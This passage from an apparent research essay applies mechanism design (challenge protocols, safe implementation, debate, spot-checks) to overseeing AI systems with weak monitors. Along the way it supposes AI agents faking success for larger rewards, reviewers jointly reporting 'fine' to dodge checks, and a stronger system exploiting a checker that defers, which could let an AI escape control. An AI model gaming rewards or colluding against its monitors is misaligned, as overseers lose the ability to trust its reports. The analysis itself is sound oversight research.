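Uniqueness can also be costly when one player, such as another company's model, is outside the overseer's control. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (Li, 2025) studies a designer who can pay one player but not the other. To guarantee a single outcome, the designer has to pay the first player extra for giving up other equilibria. This makes strong incentives expensive, so the designer does best to give that player weaker incentives than under partial implementation.

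### When the payment is a training signal

Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards for AI agents as free and unlimited, since a developer can raise a number in training without spending money. On this view, a total reward of 14 costs no more than a total of 6. But the size of a reward still matters relative to the other rewards and penalties in training.

Careful work may reduce an AI agent's reward through a penalty that the developer chose, such as a deduction for long answers or heavy use of computing time. If success earns each agent 1, partial implementation works as long as the deduction for careful work is below 1/2. With public rewards, uniqueness requires the deduction to be below 1/8 for one of three agents and below 1/4 for another. These smaller deductions put less pressure on the agents to be brief, so they use more computation.

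Larger rewards also make cheating more attractive. An agent that earns 8 when a project appears to succeed gains four times as much by faking success as one that earns 2.

A third drawback of uniqueness is noisy rewards. In the spot-check scheme for code reviewers, the overseer checks 5% of the code and gives a bonus of 24 for each correct report on it. This bonus gives honest reporting an average advantage of 0.96 per report, but an honest reviewer gets no bonus 95.5% of the time and 24 the rest of the time. The bonus for a single report therefore has a standard deviation of about 5, roughly five times the advantage that training is supposed to detect. Averaging over many reports solves the problem but requires more training.

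### A slight doubt about the facts

Moore and Repullo's protocol for selling a good worth 14 or 10 works when the buyer and seller both know its value. If the buyer says the good is worth 10, the seller can challenge the claim. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and can then buy the good for 6. Aghion and colleagues show that a little doubt about the value is enough to make the protocol fail.

Suppose high and low quality are equally likely. The seller's private evidence is wrong about 1% of the time, and the buyer's is wrong about one time in 10,000. If the buyer is honest, a seller who has seen evidence of high quality but hears the buyer say "low" should conclude that its own evidence is probably wrong, with a 99.5% chance that the good is worth 10. A challenge would probably fail and leave the seller with −4 instead of 10, so the seller does not challenge.

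The buyer can predict this, so after seeing evidence of high quality, it can say "low" and pay 10 for a good worth 14. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues prove that making the errors rarer doesn't help, and that there is also no equilibrium in which the players randomise but are almost always honest.

Slight doubt can also bring back the bad equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. That equilibrium relies on the buyer's threat to refuse the offer of 6, which is not credible when both know the good is worth 14. The threat can become credible if the evidence of low quality is almost always right whenever the two players' evidence conflicts. The buyer could then take an unexpected challenge as a sign that the seller had seen evidence of low quality. It would conclude that the good was worth 10 and refuse the offer, since accepting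 leaves it with −5 and refusing leaves it with −4. A seller who has seen evidence of high quality therefore stays silent, because it expects 10 from silence and about −2 from a challenge.

The problem extends beyond these rules. Aghion and colleagues prove that if a goal fails Maskin monotonicity, every protocol with finitely many strategies that achieves it in subgame-perfect equilibrium is vulnerable to some arbitrarily small doubt of this kind. The doubt changes only the players' information, so the result doesn't rely on strange preferences.

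*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) replies that players usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, so a designer doesn't need to worry about every possible doubt. That seems to exclude the bad equilibrium in which a buyer defers to the seller about what the good is worth to the buyer, but not the first example, in which the buyer is better informed. The reply is also less useful for AI reviewers, whose private information is mostly about the code rather than their own preferences.

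Chen and colleagues respond by changing the protocol so that players report simultaneously in the first of its two stages. A seller therefore can't revise its report after hearing the buyer's. They prove that protocols of this type can fully implement any goal when the players know the state, and that these protocols still work under small amounts of doubt. The proof requires only that players initially expect one another to be rational, not that they still do after a surprise. Given Aghion and colleagues' theorem, the result presumably depends on which small doubts the designer allows for.

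Simultaneous reports seem a sensible precaution in AI oversight too. If a weak checker receives a stronger system's claim before submitting its own report, it has good reason to defer, and the stronger system can exploit that.

### Challenges in the laboratory

A unique equilibrium is of little use if the players don't reach it. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2016) tested a challenge protocol on people. A good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who was supposed to pay half its value. The seller could challenge the buyer whether the buyer claimed a value of 70 or 20, and a challenged buyer paid a fine of 25.

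A buyer with a good worth 70 earned 35 by telling the truth if the seller did not challenge. By lying, the buyer earned 60 if the seller did not challenge, but only 20 if the seller challenged and the buyer accepted the new offer. When both players knew the value, sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of true claims. Buyers therefore earned at least 32 on average by telling the truth, compared with about 24 by lying. Even so, buyers with a high-quality good lied more than 30% of the time.

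Many buyers feared that the seller would challenge a true claim, which would make them pay the fine and lose the good. Even a buyer who expects the seller to challenge every lie does better by lying if they think a true claim has more than a 25% chance of being challenged. Aghion and colleagues confirmed that this fear mattered by removing the seller's power to challenge a claim of high quality, after which lying fell dramatically. They also found that most of the honest buyers believed lying would pay more, so much of the honesty seems to have come from the buyers' own preferences rather than the protocol.

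Both players then received evidence that was right only 95% or 90% of the time. The share of buyers who said "low" after seeing evidence of high quality rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and didn't fall with experience. Evidence that was right 99% of the time led to about as much lying as evidence that was right 95% of the time. In these noisy versions, lying remained common even when sellers could not challenge claims of high quality.

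Other people lied because they could retaliate against a challenge. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) reports that large fines provoke retaliation against justified challenges. An earlier version, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014), gives the details. The seller could put effort into making a good more valuable, and the buyer then announced its value. Challenges worked much as in Moore and Repullo's protocol, except that the good was not sold if the buyer refused the new offer.

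Buyers typically understated the value by a small amount, and sellers often did not challenge them. When sellers did challenge, buyers refused about 80% of the offers, even though accepting would have earned them more. Each refusal led to two fines and no sale. In a questionnaire two weeks earlier, participants had reported how readily they return unkind treatment, and buyers with a stronger tendency to do so told more small lies. Most pairs opted out of the protocol when they had the choice.

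Fehr and colleagues first tried to fix the incentives. Giving buyers a stronger reason to be honest reduced small lies, but only 35% of pairs chose to keep the protocol. With a lower fine, buyers told the truth only 34.5% of the time and still refused 65% of the offers that followed small understatements. In the published study, a new protocol designed to account for retaliation worked better, producing high rates of honesty and efficient trade.

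Chen and colleagues also report that their simultaneous protocol led people to tell the truth, both when they knew the facts and when they were slightly unsure. It beat several other protocols on honesty and efficiency, and people were willing to use it when they had the choice. So the earlier failures are evidence against particular designs, not against full implementation in general.

Mechanisms that rely on long chains of reasoning may be harder to fix. Aghion and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Sefton and Yavas on Abreu and Matsushima's method of splitting one decision into many. Versions with 8 and 12 stages worked less well than a version with 4, even though in theory only the longer versions give players the right incentives.

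These experiments give only indirect evidence about AI systems. A model may not resent a fine, and it may handle a hundred steps of reasoning easily. But training has a related weakness, because players who are almost always honest rarely encounter a challenge and so get little practice at responding to one. A developer would probably have to train them separately on challenges, including challenges to true claims.

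### Threats that a mistake could carry out

Many protocols eliminate bad equilibria by using outcomes that nobody wants and that never occur if everyone plays as predicted. Gavan and Penta, in *Safe Implementation*, ask what a designer can still achieve if those outcomes have to be tolerable. For each state of the world, the designer lists the *acceptable* outcomes. The designer also chooses a number k. The protocol must fully implement the designer's goal, and the outcome must still be acceptable if up to k players depart from an equilibrium, whether by mistake or because the designer misjudged their preferences.

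In state 1 of Maskin's energy protocol, Alice should choose Top and Bob should choose Left, which gives oil. If Alice chooses Bottom by mistake, they get nuclear power. The protocol is safe against a single mistake only if the authority could tolerate nuclear power in that state.

In Gavan and Penta's example, a competition authority regulates three firms, each a monopolist in its own country. The authority wants to open the markets to competition if demand in the third country is medium or high, and leave them as they are if demand is low. The firms know the demand, but the authority doesn't. The authority can achieve this goal if it is free to threaten to let the third firm go bankrupt.

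Now suppose bankruptcy is acceptable only when demand is high. The authority needs the threat of bankruptcy then, to stop the firms from acting as if demand were low. But the same rules apply when demand is low, and one firm's mistake could then cause an unacceptable bankruptcy. To be safe, the authority has to give up the threat and keep the monopolies when demand is high as well.

Punishments are hard to choose because which ones are acceptable depends on the information the protocol is trying to obtain. Gavan and Penta's condition, *comonotonicity*, strengthens Maskin monotonicity by also requiring that the outcome of a player's objection to a false claim be acceptable when the claim is true. They find economic settings where safety requires giving up little or nothing. But when players could have a wide enough range of preferences, some reasonable-sounding safety requirements are impossible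 to meet, whatever kind of equilibrium the designer assumes.

Bergemann and colleagues' menu for a weak monitor relies on a threat of this kind. If the monitor misreports a stronger system's bias, the rewards sometimes make an extreme action the stronger system's best choice. In the earlier example, the state is between 0 and 1 and the high extreme is 1.8. Suppose the low extreme is equally far out, at −0.8, and an honest monitor sometimes misreads the bias by 0.1 in either direction. Each misreading raises the human's average squared loss from zero to about 0.08. Without the menu, the monitor would be free to pursue its own bias of 0.1, and the human's loss would be 0.01 when the monitor reads the stronger system's bias correctly and about 0.02 on average when it misreads it. The menu is therefore worse for the human if the monitor misreads the bias more than about 14% of the time.

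That calculation treats an extreme action as just a large error. If the action were to delete a database or disable a safety system, even a rare misreading could be unacceptable. The overseer could block extreme actions before they take effect, but the monitor's only incentive to report honestly is to avoid their effects. If it knew that the overseer would block them, it would lose that incentive. A safer menu would use extreme actions that the monitor dislikes but the overseer can tolerate, such as shutting down the task. Such actions may not exist for every task.

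### Correct answers that the protocol rejects

Debate protocols can also reject some true answers in order to exclude false ones. In the October 2026 protocol in which Bob checks a random subclaim, Alice loses immediately if her argument is too sensitive to mistakes. Suppose she argues that a drug works because more than half of 90 trials support it, and the overseer allows a sensitivity of at most 4. She then needs at least 60 supporting trials, so if only 46 to 59 trials support the drug, her claim is true but she can't win with this argument.

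The overseer could accept the closest cases by raising the limit to 46. But after three rounds, the guaranteed chance of catching a false answer would fall from 1 in 64 to 1 in 97,336. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 290,000 repetitions instead of 191. Prover-estimator debate has a similar trade-off, since a higher stability value lets in more arguments but shrinks the guaranteed reward for honesty.

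The lost answers may also be unrepresentative, since arguments that depend on every step are common in mathematics and security. An overseer that trains a system only on questions with robust arguments would get little assurance about its answers to other questions.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. If the question goes to a human expert, the main loss is time. If the overseer treats a rejection as evidence that the answer is false, the protocol prevents some errors but creates others.

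### Paying for uniqueness or watching for failure

The alternative is to use a cheaper protocol with a good equilibrium and monitor it for signs of a bad one. In the project with two agents, suppose success is worth 100 to the overseer. With partial implementation, the overseer pays 4 and keeps 96. If both agents are careless, only a quarter of projects succeed, so it keeps 24 per project on average, 72 less than in the good equilibrium. Uniqueness with public wages costs an extra 2 per project.

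Partial implementation is therefore cheaper as long as the agents are in the bad equilibrium for less than about 2.8% of projects. Monitoring makes that easy to achieve. Careful agents never fail in this example, so a single failed project shows that something is wrong. Even if the bad equilibrium were certain to arise once in every thousand projects, the overseer would usually notice within a few projects and could then change the rules.

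Code review is a harder case because a missed flaw isn't immediately visible. Suppose the reviewers always report "fine", and the overseer checks 5% of the code. After 200 pieces, the overseer will have checked about ten, of which about five are flawed. An honest reviewer would miss all five only one time in 100,000, so the overseer could be confident that something was wrong. But by then about 100 flawed pieces would have passed review. That may be tolerable for ordinary bugs that someone can fix later, but not if one of the flaws lets an AI system escape the overseer's control.

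The same checks could instead support a bonus that makes honesty the only equilibrium. This would require a larger and noisier reward, but no more human work. When an overseer already has a random supply of true answers, uniqueness adds little burden and seems worth having.

The choice is harder when the overseer doesn't know the true answers, because monitoring is then weakest and uniqueness depends on stronger assumptions. Private pay works only if agents can't prove their terms to each other, a challenge protocol requires players who are nearly certain of the facts, and the monitor's menu requires accurate measurements of the stronger system's bias. An overseer that relies on one of these designs still has to monitor whether the design's assumptions hold. It can do some of this without knowing the answers, for example by searching for messages between agents or planting a false claim to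 see whether anyone challenges it.
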